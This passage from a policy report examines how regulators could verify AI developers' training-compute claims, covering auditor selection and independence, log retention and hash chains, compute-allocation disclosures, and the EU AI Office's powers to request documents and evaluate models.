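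Evidence from finance supports the same conclusion. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial, but a market with sophisticated auditors and large clients is closer to AI than textile dyeing is.

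### Leaving the choice to the company, or taking it away

The US responded to the Enron scandal by supervising auditors more closely. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. It inspects firms annually if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years otherwise. Its inspectors pick individual audits and go through the working papers. It has had trouble carrying out inspections abroad, notably in China. Listed companies still pay their auditors and choose them through a committee of the board. Three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but this did not become law.

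A "PCAOB for AI" would therefore provide a check similar to the repeat measurements in Gujarat, and perhaps a stronger one, because its inspectors could examine how the auditor reached a conclusion. It would not by itself change who picks and pays the auditor.

Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Britain's financial regulators can require a bank or other regulated firm to obtain a report on a particular question from a "skilled person", typically an accountancy, law or consulting firm. The regulator can appoint the skilled person itself or let the firm propose one for approval, and the firm pays either way. Anyone who provides services to the firm on the matter must give the skilled person reasonable help, and a court can order them to do so.

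That model would suit a disputed compute figure fairly well. The regulator could ask a narrow question, such as how many chips a certain run used between two dates, without employing its own cluster engineers. The cloud company whose invoices show 30 days of use would also have a duty to help. Taxpayers would not have to pay. The weakness is that the firm can be allowed to propose the auditor, and a developer would naturally propose one it expected to get on with.

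The EU goes further and leaves the choice of evaluator to the Commission, which may appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose AI model on its behalf under Article 92(2) of the AI Act. The rules for choosing them are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, less than two weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

Article 4 gives the Commission several ways to find an expert. The standard one is an open call, which can also produce a standing list from which the Commission can later pick people without a new procedure. Such a list would matter a good deal for compute claims, because a new call for every doubtful figure could take longer than the training run. The Commission can also directly appoint members of the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that the AI Act set up to advise on such models, or use the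 EU's ordinary procurement rules.

Article 3 lists factors the Commission must consider before it treats an expert as independent. They include any ownership, governance, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider; earlier appointments by the Commission; and contracts with any provider, including the one under evaluation, over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must make a declaration of interest and remain independent for the whole appointment. The Commission must also assess the expert's information security before the appointment, which should reassure developers that have to share their logs.

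The 12-month check requires the Commission to take such contracts into account, but a contract does not automatically rule anyone out. This flexibility is probably necessary. Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even thinner than the Office's own staff, and a strict ban on anyone who had recently worked for any provider could empty it. But Article 3 sets no waiting period after an evaluation, so an expert could finish one and go to work for the provider the next month.

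Providers can object to an expert, with reasons, but they have no veto. The Commission may dismiss the expert if a provider's objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. It may also do so if changed circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to keep secrets safe. The high bar for objections is sensible because a developer that had reported a false figure could otherwise block every competent candidate.

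### American laws on AI auditors in 2026

US states have begun to include auditors in their AI laws, mostly letting the developer choose the auditor. Illinois was the first to require audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act applies to frontier AI firms with more than $500 million in revenue, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the auditor must be independent and suitably experienced, receive all the materials the audit requires, and follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules.

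Illinois audits check whether a company follows its own published safety framework (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). An auditor would have a reason to ask for the logs if the framework ties a precaution to the amount of training compute, but otherwise might not examine the compute figure.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September. Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. Assembly Bill 1405 requires the state to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", an assessment of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. CIO Dive reports that the register will come with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.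 OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

But neither California's nor New York's law on frontier models requires an audit, as the law firm Cooley (2026) notes. California will therefore have registered auditors, but frontier developers won't have to hire them. Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor and lets them choose which one.

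Other proposals would combine the two. DLA Piper reports that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee verification organisations and require large developers to retain one. Virginia has told its officials to study whether a similar system is feasible. A bill published by the New York State Senate would allow only state-accredited verifiers to verify a developer's annual report, and would require the responsible office to review its rules every year in light of changes in the verifier market.

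The table compares these arrangements on the points that the Gujarat trial changed.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the verifier | Who pays | Check on the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Factory | Factory | Certification, but little follow-up |
| Gujarat, trial | Researchers, at random | Central fund | 20% of readings repeated |
| US listed companies | Company's board | Company | PCAOB inspections |
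| UK section 166 | Regulator, or firm with its approval | Firm | Regulator receives the report |
| EU Article 92(2) | Commission | Commission | Commission can dismiss the expert |
| Illinois | Developer | Developer | Rules on independence and experience |
| US federal draft | Developer, from licensed organisations | Developer | Federal licence and oversight |

The arrangements in Illinois and the federal draft seem uncomfortably similar to Gujarat's old audit system. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Gujarat regulator barely read the audits it received, and an American audit firm risks lawsuits and the loss of a valuable reputation. But Enron's auditor faced the same risks and still approved misleading accounts.

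### A market with a handful of auditees

Gujarat had hundreds of factories and, in the trial's first year, 42 audit firms. Stein and colleagues assumed a market of six AI developers for one of their calculations. The EU's lower threshold will cover more companies than that, but few train the very largest models, which changes how several of the safeguards work.

Taking away the developer's choice of auditor carries over most easily. A regulator can assign auditors to six companies as well as to 473, and it could draw them at random from those without a conflict of interest. A central fund would also work. If each audit cost $1 million, the six developers would pay $6 million a year in total, a trivial amount compared with what they spend on training their models. The regulator should set the fee high enough to pay for a proper examination of the logs, because an auditor who charges much less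 than that costs is probably not doing one.

Limits on how much of its income an auditor can get from one client are much harder to apply. Brundage and colleagues note that in other fields, a client that brings in more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees counts as a threat to its independence. An audit firm that worked only for all six developers would get an average of 17% of its income from each, which is above even the 15% limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI might need a higher limit, or audit firms that also do other kinds of work. The second option favours large accounting firms over small specialists, even though the specialists are the most likely to understand a scheduler log.

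Rotating audit firms poses a confidentiality risk that it didn't pose in Gujarat. Suppose three firms audit six competing developers, and every developer has to change firms every three years. After nine years, each firm could have read the logs of all six developers, who would have good reason to complain. The regulator could reduce this exposure by rotating the lead auditor within a firm instead, though that would do less to make the firm independent of its client.

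The threat of striking off a dishonest audit firm is also weaker when there are only three. Auditors would know that the regulator might hesitate to remove a third of the country's capacity to audit. Fines on the firm and bans on individual auditors would be easier to carry out. Auditors would also face more temptation, because an AI developer can offer an engineer a job that pays several times what the audit firm does, whereas a textile plant could offer its auditor only a few hundred dollars and the promise of more work. A waiting period before auditors may join a company they have audited would help, but it would make audit work less attractive to people who are already hard to recruit.

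A small market does make it cheaper to check the auditors. With six audits a year, a regulator could afford to have a second auditor repeat them all. Repeating 20% would mean about one a year, and a developer that kept the same false figure on file for three years would have only a 49% chance of a repeat audit. The regulator would probably need to repeat all six, because some false reports survived the reforms in Gujarat, and a single false report among six developers could concern the largest model in the world, whereas a few bad readings among hundreds of factories do limited harm.

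The college staff in Gujarat could return ten days later and measure the same chimney because the factory was still running, but a second auditor of a finished training run can only check the records the first auditor used, if the developer has kept them.

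## Records that must exist before an audit

Five kinds of record matter most to an auditor reconstructing a finished training run. One uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file.

| Record | What it contains | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log | Each job's name, owner, chips, start and end | How many chips the job held, and for how long | What the chips were computing |
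| Chip telemetry | Regular readings of each chip's activity and power use | How hard the chips were working | Which model the work was for |
| Run configuration | Parameter count, number format, batch size | Which parameter count and peak speed belong in the formulas | Whether the run went as planned |
| Checkpoint hashes and dates | A fingerprint of each saved copy of the model, with its date and step number | How far training had got by a given day | How many chips it took |
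| Token counts | A running total of the text the model has processed | The data figure in the parameter formula | Other work that counts, such as generating synthetic data |

Together these records supply every input to both formulas. For the developer that reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP, an auditor would use the scheduler log to correct the training time and the token count to correct the amount of data, and both formulas would then give the true total.

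Checkpoints make an understated token count harder to hide because each one carries a step number. A model learns in steps and processes one batch of text in each. If the batch was 16 million tokens, the 13.3 trillion tokens that the developer reported would take about 830,000 steps, but the real run took almost 2.2 million. A single checkpoint from step 1,500,000 would contradict the report.

Telemetry is easier to misread. NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool reports "utilisation" as the share of time in which a chip was running anything. That can be close to 100% while the chip performs only 40% of the arithmetic it is capable of. The hardware formula needs the share of possible arithmetic performed, so a developer that kept only the tool's utilisation figure would be missing one of the formula's inputs.

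### Storage is cheap, but default settings delete

Suppose the cluster writes one entry of 100 bytes per chip per minute, enough for a chip number, a time, a job number and a few readings. Over the example's 30 days that comes to:

20,000 chips × 43,200 minutes × 100 bytes ≈ 86 gigabytes

The finished model, with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. Ten years of such log entries for the whole cluster would take up about 10.5 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk. Logs for each chip do become unwieldy to read, as Erben and colleagues complain, but that is no reason to delete them.

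Checkpoints are the exception. A full checkpoint also holds the working data needed to resume training, and for this model it could easily exceed a terabyte, so developers have good reason to delete most of them. A hash is only 32 bytes, and it lets an auditor confirm later that a surviving checkpoint is the one the developer saved on a certain day. If the checkpoint has been deleted, though, the auditor can't learn anything about its contents from the hash. A sensible compromise would be to keep every hash and a few full checkpoints spread across the run.

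Records are more likely to be lost through neglect than for lack of storage space. Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring program, deletes its data after 15 days by default, so the telemetry from the first half of a 30-day run would be gone by the time the run finished. Slurm, a common scheduler, keeps job records in its accounting database until an administrator sets it to purge them, so those records are more likely to survive.

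*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies keep a second set of records for the state, much as banks keep records to prevent money laundering and some countries make telecoms companies retain data on their customers' activities. It argued that billing information and basic data on hardware use would probably be enough to tell whether a customer was training a large model, and how much compute it had used. Answering more detailed questions, such as what kind of data went into the model, would require access to the customer's code.

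Heim and colleagues based their case on President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which would have required cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those training highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The technical argument still holds, and an invoice may well last longer than the developer's own logs because companies keep invoices for their accounts and taxes. But without a legal duty, a cloud company has no particular reason to keep detailed usage data once the customer has paid.

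### What EU law makes a provider keep

The central duty is in Article 53 of the EU AI Act (European Commission consolidated text, July 2026). A provider must draw up technical documentation for its model, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include the architecture and number of parameters, the number of data points, the computational resources used ("e.g. number of floating point operations"), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption.

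This duty applies below the 10^25 threshold too. The developer in the example would have to state its training time as well as its compute, so it would have to put the false 11.6 days in writing. But Article 53 exempts providers that release their models openly, with public parameters and architecture, unless the model poses systemic risk. A provider of an open model that understates its compute to get under the threshold might therefore escape the duty to document that compute. Anyone could still count the model's parameters, but not the tokens used to train it.

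Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires providers from outside the EU, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, to appoint an authorised representative, who must keep the documentation for 10 years after the model goes on the EU market. A French company like Mistral does not need a representative, and Article 53 sets no period for how long providers themselves must keep the documentation.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which providers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, largely fills this gap for its signatories. They promise to update their documentation when something relevant changes and to keep the earlier versions until 10 years after the model went on the market. An auditor could use the earlier versions to find changes that the developer should explain, such as a fall in the compute figure from 2.1 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^24.

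Signatories also promise to protect the documentation from "unintended alterations", which covers a corrupted file or a careless edit but not a provider deliberately rewriting its own figures. The code's optional form asks for the number of parameters and the energy used in training, each to at least two significant figures. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the form also covers compute. A provider may enter "N/A" for energy if its cloud company has not supplied the necessary information, but it must then describe what is missing. An auditor may therefore have no energy figure to compare with the training time.

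The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 come closest to addressing the raw records. They describe the hardware method as tracking chip use. If the number of chips changes during a run, the provider can calculate the compute for each period and add up the results, which would be hard to do accurately without a scheduler log. But the Commission expects the provider to document only its method, assumptions and uncertainties, and accepts its "best judgement" that the estimate is within the 30% margin. PPC Land reports that a provider notifying the Commission about a model over the threshold must likewise supply the estimate and the method behind it.

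None of these texts expressly requires raw logs. A provider that deleted its scheduler log the day after training could still produce everything Annex XI names. The Commission might argue that the log falls under the annex's "other relevant details related to the training", but that phrase describes the contents of a summary document, and a court could easily read it more narrowly. Even *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Erben and colleagues, recommends documenting only specifications, averages and a duration.

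The Commission could change this without a new law. Article 53(5) empowers it to adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, that specify how providers must measure and calculate the compute and energy figures, so that the documentation is "comparable and verifiable". A figure seems hard to verify if the provider is free to discard the measurements behind it. A delegated act could require providers to base each figure on a scheduler log and to keep that log for as long as the documentation. A provider might object that a power to define methods does not extend to storage.

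Any such rule would come too late for the oldest models. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with their obligations. A run that finished in early 2024 might therefore get its first official documentation more than three years later, from whatever files are left.

### Audit papers and shredders

American financial law is stricter about retention, but its best-known rule applies to the auditor. After Arthur Andersen shredded papers about its audit client Enron as the scandal broke, Congress passed section 802 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires auditors of listed companies to keep their working papers for five years. The Securities and Exchange Commission extended this to seven years, and its rule explicitly covers documents that contradict the auditor's final conclusions.

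A similar rule for compute audits would preserve the auditor's copies of the logs, so a second auditor could repeat the work years later. The copies would also show whether the first auditor had seen the 30 days and ignored them. The rule would not preserve any logs for a model that nobody has audited, because only the developer would have them.

Section 802 also made it a crime to destroy, alter or falsify any record in order to obstruct a federal investigation, including one that has not yet begun. The law applies to everyone and carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, so an engineer who wiped a scheduler log to mislead a federal agency could go to prison. But the prosecutor has to prove intent, so a company whose monitoring software has always deleted everything after 15 days has not broken this law. It also concerns matters within federal jurisdiction, whereas the compute threshold in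 SB 53 is set by California law.

The threat of prison discourages people from destroying records once they expect trouble, but it does not require anyone to create records or to keep them until then. The EU rules have a similar weakness. The Commission can fine a provider for failing to produce a document that the law requires, but it is unclear whether the law requires the scheduler log. A duty to retain records for compute claims would have to start on the first day of training, before anyone knows whether the figure will be disputed.

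### How a hash chain exposes later changes

A surviving log is only useful if nobody has edited it. Checking this with a cryptographic hash function takes little computation. The function turns a file of any length into a short number, which is 32 bytes long for SHA-256, the usual choice. If a single character in the file changes, the hash is completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

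A hash chain applies this function to a log, one entry at a time:

1. The logging program writes the first entry and calculates its hash, h₁.
2. When it writes the second entry, it joins h₁ to that entry and hashes the two together to get h₂. It continues in the same way, so that each hash depends on the new entry and on the hash before it: hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ).
3. Every midnight, the developer sends the latest hash to an outsider, such as the regulator or an auditor, who files it with the date.
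4. When an audit begins, the auditor gets the log, recalculates the chain from the first entry and compares each midnight's value with the one on file.

Suppose that after the run, the developer relabels everything from day 12 onwards as exploratory research. The hash for day 12 changes, and so does every later hash, because each one depends on the hash before it. The hashes the auditor has on file now match the log only through day 11, which shows that someone changed the log and where the changes begin. If the developer instead deletes everything after day 11, the auditor can tell that entries are missing because there are 30 hashes on file and the log accounts for only 11 of them.

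Without the deposit, the chain gives little protection against tampering, because anyone who holds the whole log can alter an entry and recalculate all the later hashes. For the example's 864 million entries, this would take an ordinary laptop less than an hour. A developer that deposits one hash at the end of the month can rewrite the whole month's entries first, whereas daily deposits give it only until midnight to change that day's entries.

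Depositing hashes reveals almost nothing confidential. The 30 values take up 960 bytes, and nobody can work backwards from them to the log. The exception is a hash of something short and predictable. If a developer deposited a hash of its chip count, a competitor could hash every number up to a million and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to the entry before hashing it prevents this, as long as the developer keeps that number for the auditor.

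A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the program wrote it. If the developer's software labelled the training job as research from the start, the chain would preserve the false label. It also cannot reveal a job that the software never logged. Requiring entries at fixed intervals helps a little, because 20,000 chips that each log one entry a minute must produce 28.8 million entries a day, and an auditor can count them. The developer could also run two chains with different contents and show the auditor the one it preferred, so the outsider should accept only one chain for each cluster.

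Even so, daily deposits make lying much harder. Without them, the developer in the example could wait until the run had finished, when it knew the total, and then adjust every document to show a shorter run. With a chain, it would have to start falsifying entries on day 12, while the run was still going, and keep them consistent for 18 days with invoices and electricity bills it had not yet seen.

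The remaining weakness is that the developer writes the entries. A cloud company or an independently installed meter could keep a separate chain for the auditor to compare with the developer's. Erben and colleagues describe a more ambitious proposal by Yonadav Shavit, in which the chips log their own activity and regulators regularly inspect those logs. They note that the technology is not available yet and that the proposal would need worldwide cooperation from governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers.

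### A database of everything the company computes

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed much broader records. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argued that AI companies should regularly report what they use their compute for and have third-party auditors check the reports. A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out how this might work. Dean and Larsen want to slow AI development by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable, and nobody could trust a company's promise to do that without knowing where its compute goes.

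Each company would keep a database covering all the compute it uses, measured in chip-hours. Every entry would record the type of chip and the time window. The other fields depend on the kind of work:

- For research and development, including training, the entry names the job's owner and the code and datasets it used. It also links to any jobs or AI agents that this job started, and to the agent that started it, if there was one.
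- For serving customers, it records the account, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the output feeds back into training. It includes the transcript unless the customer has an agreement that the company will not retain its data.
- Internal use of models has similar fields, plus a link to any research jobs that the model launched.
- Monitoring, in which one model checks the work of others, has a link to the work it checked.

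The company then converts the hours for each type of chip into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents, because chip types differ in speed. It adds up the converted hours and publishes the conversion ratios. It classifies each job, partly with AI and partly by hand, by whether the job helps to make models more capable. Finally, it estimates how much capacity stood idle, for example because chips were spares, had broken down or had not yet started work.

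To account for a whole company's compute, an auditor needs the idle estimate to reconcile the totals. Two weeks on a cluster of 20,000 chips contain 6.72 million chip-hours. If the logged jobs add up to 6.1 million and idle chips account for another 0.4 million, 0.22 million chip-hours remain unexplained.

Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish a summary perhaps every two weeks. In their example, 64% of compute goes to research that improves capabilities, 19% goes to serving customers and 7% is idle. The summary would give an estimated error rate and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as not improving capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the summary somewhere that false statements have legal consequences,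 and they expect this to make chief executives and boards check the numbers themselves.

They don't think the basic system is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. They worry most about compute outside the company's own systems and misclassified research, and point out that both can happen without anyone intending to deceive. They argue that additional audit measures could hold the error to about 6% even under significant adversarial pressure, though this is an estimate for a system nobody has built. When Larsen and Dean reposted the proposal on the group's blog, they wrote that they had published it relatively quickly and were not very confident in any particular detail.

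Dean and Larsen's 6% error and the 30% error that the EU guidelines allow measure different things. The EU margin applies to one model's training compute. If the 6% is a share of all the compute a company uses, an entire training run could fit within it. At 40% utilisation, 6% of a fleet of 100,000 H100s would perform 10^25 operations in 48 days, and 6% of a million H100s would do so in less than five.

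The database would still be a great help to someone checking a single claim, since it would hold the dates and chip-hours of every training job. But it would need a few more fields. The entries for research and development do not name the model, so an auditor would have to work out from the code and datasets which jobs belonged to which model. These entries also give compute only in chip-hours, so the company would have to record each job's number format and measured utilisation to allow conversion to FLOP.

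## What the EU AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand many of the records that would fill a database like Dean and Larsen's, although EU law does not require companies to build one. Under Article 91 of the AI Act it can request documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose AI model, and under Article 92 it can evaluate the model. To check a compute claim, it has to try an Article 91 request first.

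### Requests for documents and information

According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can request the documentation that a provider must already draw up, along with "any additional information" it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. For the developer that reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the documentation would only repeat the false figure of 11.6 days, but the additional information could show that this figure is false. The scheduler log, the training log and the cloud invoices all help to show whether the developer should have notified the Commission that its model was over the threshold, so Article 91 seems clearly to cover a request for them.

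This second category also helps with open models, because providers exempt from documenting their compute still have to answer requests. The Commission can ask for the compute figure because it needs it to decide whether the exemption applies.

In each request, the Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. For the example, a request might look like this:

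- **Legal basis and purpose:** Article 91(1), to establish whether the provider should have notified the model under Article 52.
- **Information:** every scheduler entry for jobs that used the model's code or training data, the training log with step numbers, the cloud invoices for the same months, and an explanation of any computation the provider left out of its total.
- **Deadline:** three weeks.
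- **Warning:** the fines under Article 101.

The three weeks are only an example, because Article 91 sets no minimum or maximum. Under Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the European Commission must consider everyone's interests when it sets a deadline, and it can grant an extension if the provider asks before the deadline and gives good reasons. The regulation also allows for providers to share information in real time, and the Commission decides how and for how long. This could suit a training run that is still under way, but the regulation covers only how information is sent and does not expand what the Commission may request.

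The provider or its EU representative must answer an Article 91 request. Lawyers may reply on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they send. The Commission cannot use Article 91 to directly question the engineer who ran the training job. It can ask the company what she knows, but lawyers will probably edit the answer.

A request also cannot bring back a deleted record, and a developer that kept no telemetry can truthfully say so.

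Outsiders can prompt a request. The scientific panel that advises the Commission can ask for one if at least a third of its members agree, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. A simple majority of the panel can also issue a formal alert, which can lead the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk. An expert who thinks a model performs too well for its reported compute can therefore take that suspicion to the panel. Employees can use a secure channel that the AI Office has opened for people who work with providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. With a tip that the run lasted a month, the Office would know which 18 days of logs to request.

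### When the Commission may evaluate a model

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The first is to assess the provider's compliance if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, but only for models that already count as posing systemic risk. In either case, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

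A dispute about the threshold fits the first ground much better, because it concerns whether the model belongs in the systemic-risk category. The Commission would then have to explain why the answers it received were insufficient. That is easy if the developer ignored half the questions, but harder in the example, where the file is complete and both estimates agree. The Commission could argue that a figure it cannot verify is insufficient by definition. That reading seems reasonable, but no EU court has ruled on it.

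Before it requests information or access, the AI Office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider. For a dialogue before an access request, Article 92 suggests internal testing, safeguards and risk procedures as topics, and does not mention compute. A conversation is probably the quickest way to clear up an odd figure if the developer is honest, since an engineer might explain in ten minutes that the team counted recomputation. But it also warns a dishonest developer which records the Office intends to examine.

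If the Office goes ahead, Article 2 of the implementing regulation sets out the access it can demand. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers themselves, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission must adopt a decision that specifies the technical means, the components and the time limit. It can ask for the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Access can extend to everything the provider's own employees can access. The provider must also remove technical obstacles that would materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum connection speeds.

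For a compute claim, some of this access is more useful than the rest:

| Access | What it would show in the example | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the finished model | How well the model performs | Nearly everything about compute |
| Weights | That the model has 100 billion parameters | How much text it processed |
| Source code | The batch size and planned number of steps, if the training code is included | Whether the run followed the plan |
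| Everything an employee can open | Possibly the scheduler log, checkpoints and internal messages | Work that the company never recorded |

The weights would confirm the parameter count, which the developer reported truthfully. The training code is more promising because developers often write the planned length of a run into it so that the program can lower the learning rate (the size of each correction to the parameters) on schedule. A plan for 2.2 million steps would contradict the reported token count, as would a checkpoint from late in the run.

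The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that could record what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This makes sense for safety tests, since a provider that watched them could train its model to pass. There is less reason to do it when checking compute, and without the logs the provider would struggle to find out later whether somebody had copied its weights. If the scheduler log is part of a hash chain, a gap would also make the record harder for everyone to verify, so the Commission should leave that log running.

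### Does "hosting" include the training cluster?

"Hosting" normally means running a finished model so that customers can use it. The chips that do this may be in a different building, or on a different continent, from the ones that trained the model. If Article 2 uses the word this way, the Commission can ask for access to the servers that run the model for customers, but not necessarily to the cluster whose records show 30 days of training.

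The Commission could reply that the list in Article 2 is illustrative. It begins with "may include", and it extends to all levels of access that employees have. An engineer on the training team can normally open the scheduler's job history, so an evaluator with the same access could open it too. Some clusters also both train models and serve them. If the 20,000 chips that trained the example's model now serve it to customers, they are hosting infrastructure on any reading, and their scheduler database may still contain the entries from the training run.

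The provider's best counterargument is that an implementing regulation cannot give the Commission more power than the Act does. Article 92(3) of the Act provides for access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", which on this argument includes weights and code but not records of chip use. However, an evaluation under the first ground is meant to assess compliance, and compliance with the duty to notify depends on compute, so a court could side with either the provider or the Commission.

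The Commission can avoid most of this argument by demanding the log under Article 91, which covers information of any kind. But the provider would then prepare the copy itself. To check whether the copy matched the original, an evaluator would want to look at the scheduler database on the cluster, and it is uncertain whether the evaluator has the right to do that.

### Premises and cloud companies

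Neither article mentions entering a building. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office lists its powers as requests for information, access to models, risk mitigation measures, fines, and restrictions or recalls. EU courts have required a clear legal basis for intrusions into business premises since *Hoechst v Commission* (1989), so it would be hard to interpret "access" as including a right of entry.

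The European Union's AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026 and gave the AI Office new powers over some AI systems, which are products built around a model, such as chatbots. The Office is now exclusively responsible for most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. It also supervises systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems it has the powers of a market surveillance authority, the kind of body that checks whether products on sale comply with EU law.

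| Power | Over models | Over these AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes | Yes, by simple request or by decision |
| Get technical access | Yes | Yes |
| Enter premises in the EU | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Question staff on site | Not mentioned | Yes, during an inspection |
| Order a company to keep records | Not mentioned | Yes |

The EU legislators included a power of entry for systems but not in Articles 91 and 92, which suggests the omission was deliberate. The power to order a company to keep data would be particularly useful for checking compute claims, since nothing else in the Act expressly requires a provider to keep its scheduler log. But the Office can use this power only to assess whether a system complies.

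A company may well fall under both sets of powers. OpenAI develops both ChatGPT and the models behind it, so the AI Office could inspect an OpenAI office in the EU because of the chatbot. It would have to tell the company the subject and purpose of the inspection, and it couldn't honestly give the chatbot as the reason if it was looking for training logs. It is less clear what it could do with a training log it found by chance. The Omnibus limits the use of collected information to the purposes of "this Regulation", which means the whole AI Act, including the rules on models. In competition law, under *Dow Benelux v Commission* (1989), the Commission can't use inspection documents for an unrelated case but may open a new inquiry into what it found. The equivalent under the AI Act would be an Article 91 request for the same log.

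Article 91 leaves a bigger gap around cloud companies, because it obliges only the provider of "the general-purpose AI model concerned" or its representative to supply information. A company that only rents out chips is neither, so the Commission cannot compel it to hand over the invoice that would show 30 days of use. A cloud company that also provides models has to answer only about those models. Google, for example, must answer questions about Gemini, but the Commission has no right under Article 91 to ask it how many of its chips Anthropic used to train Claude.

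Other EU laws let the Commission request information from third parties, but the AI Act has no similar provision for models. In a competition case, the Commission can send a request to any company, including a supplier that is not under suspicion. Under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, it can question other businesses that may know about a suspected infringement.

The Commission can still ask the developer for its copy of the invoice and the usage records available from its cloud account. This evidence has some value, but it comes from the company under suspicion. The cloud company could digitally sign its records so that the Commission can check that the developer has not altered them. It could also give the records to the Commission voluntarily, if its contract with the developer allows this.

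Both articles also apply only to providers, and a company becomes one by placing a model on the EU market. A developer that trains a huge model and keeps it for its own research may argue that neither article applies to it, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. That argument is much weaker once the model is on the market, because the Act then expressly requires the provider to document the amount of compute used to train it.

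### What the Office has asked so far

Until August 2026 the Commission had to rely on voluntary cooperation. An AI Office official said in March that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The Office still describes its informal talks with providers, called "technical compliance dialogues", as a first tool of choice and intends to use its formal powers where these talks are not enough.

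The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. They were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose company represents model providers in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

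In EU competition cases, a "simple" request for information is one a company may ignore, but if it replies, it must not give incorrect or misleading information. A request by formal decision is binding, and the company can challenge it in court. The Omnibus makes the same distinction for AI systems, but Article 91 does not. Under its text, the provider "shall supply" the information. In practice, the Commission seems to have introduced two stages. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a further request, and that failure to answer that one can lead to a fine. A developer with a compute figure it would rather not disclose could gain some weeks by waiting for the second request, though this would also draw attention to it.

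In an interview reported by Euractiv, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered cybersecurity and physical protection against theft of the models, the access developers give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of released models. Separately, the Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

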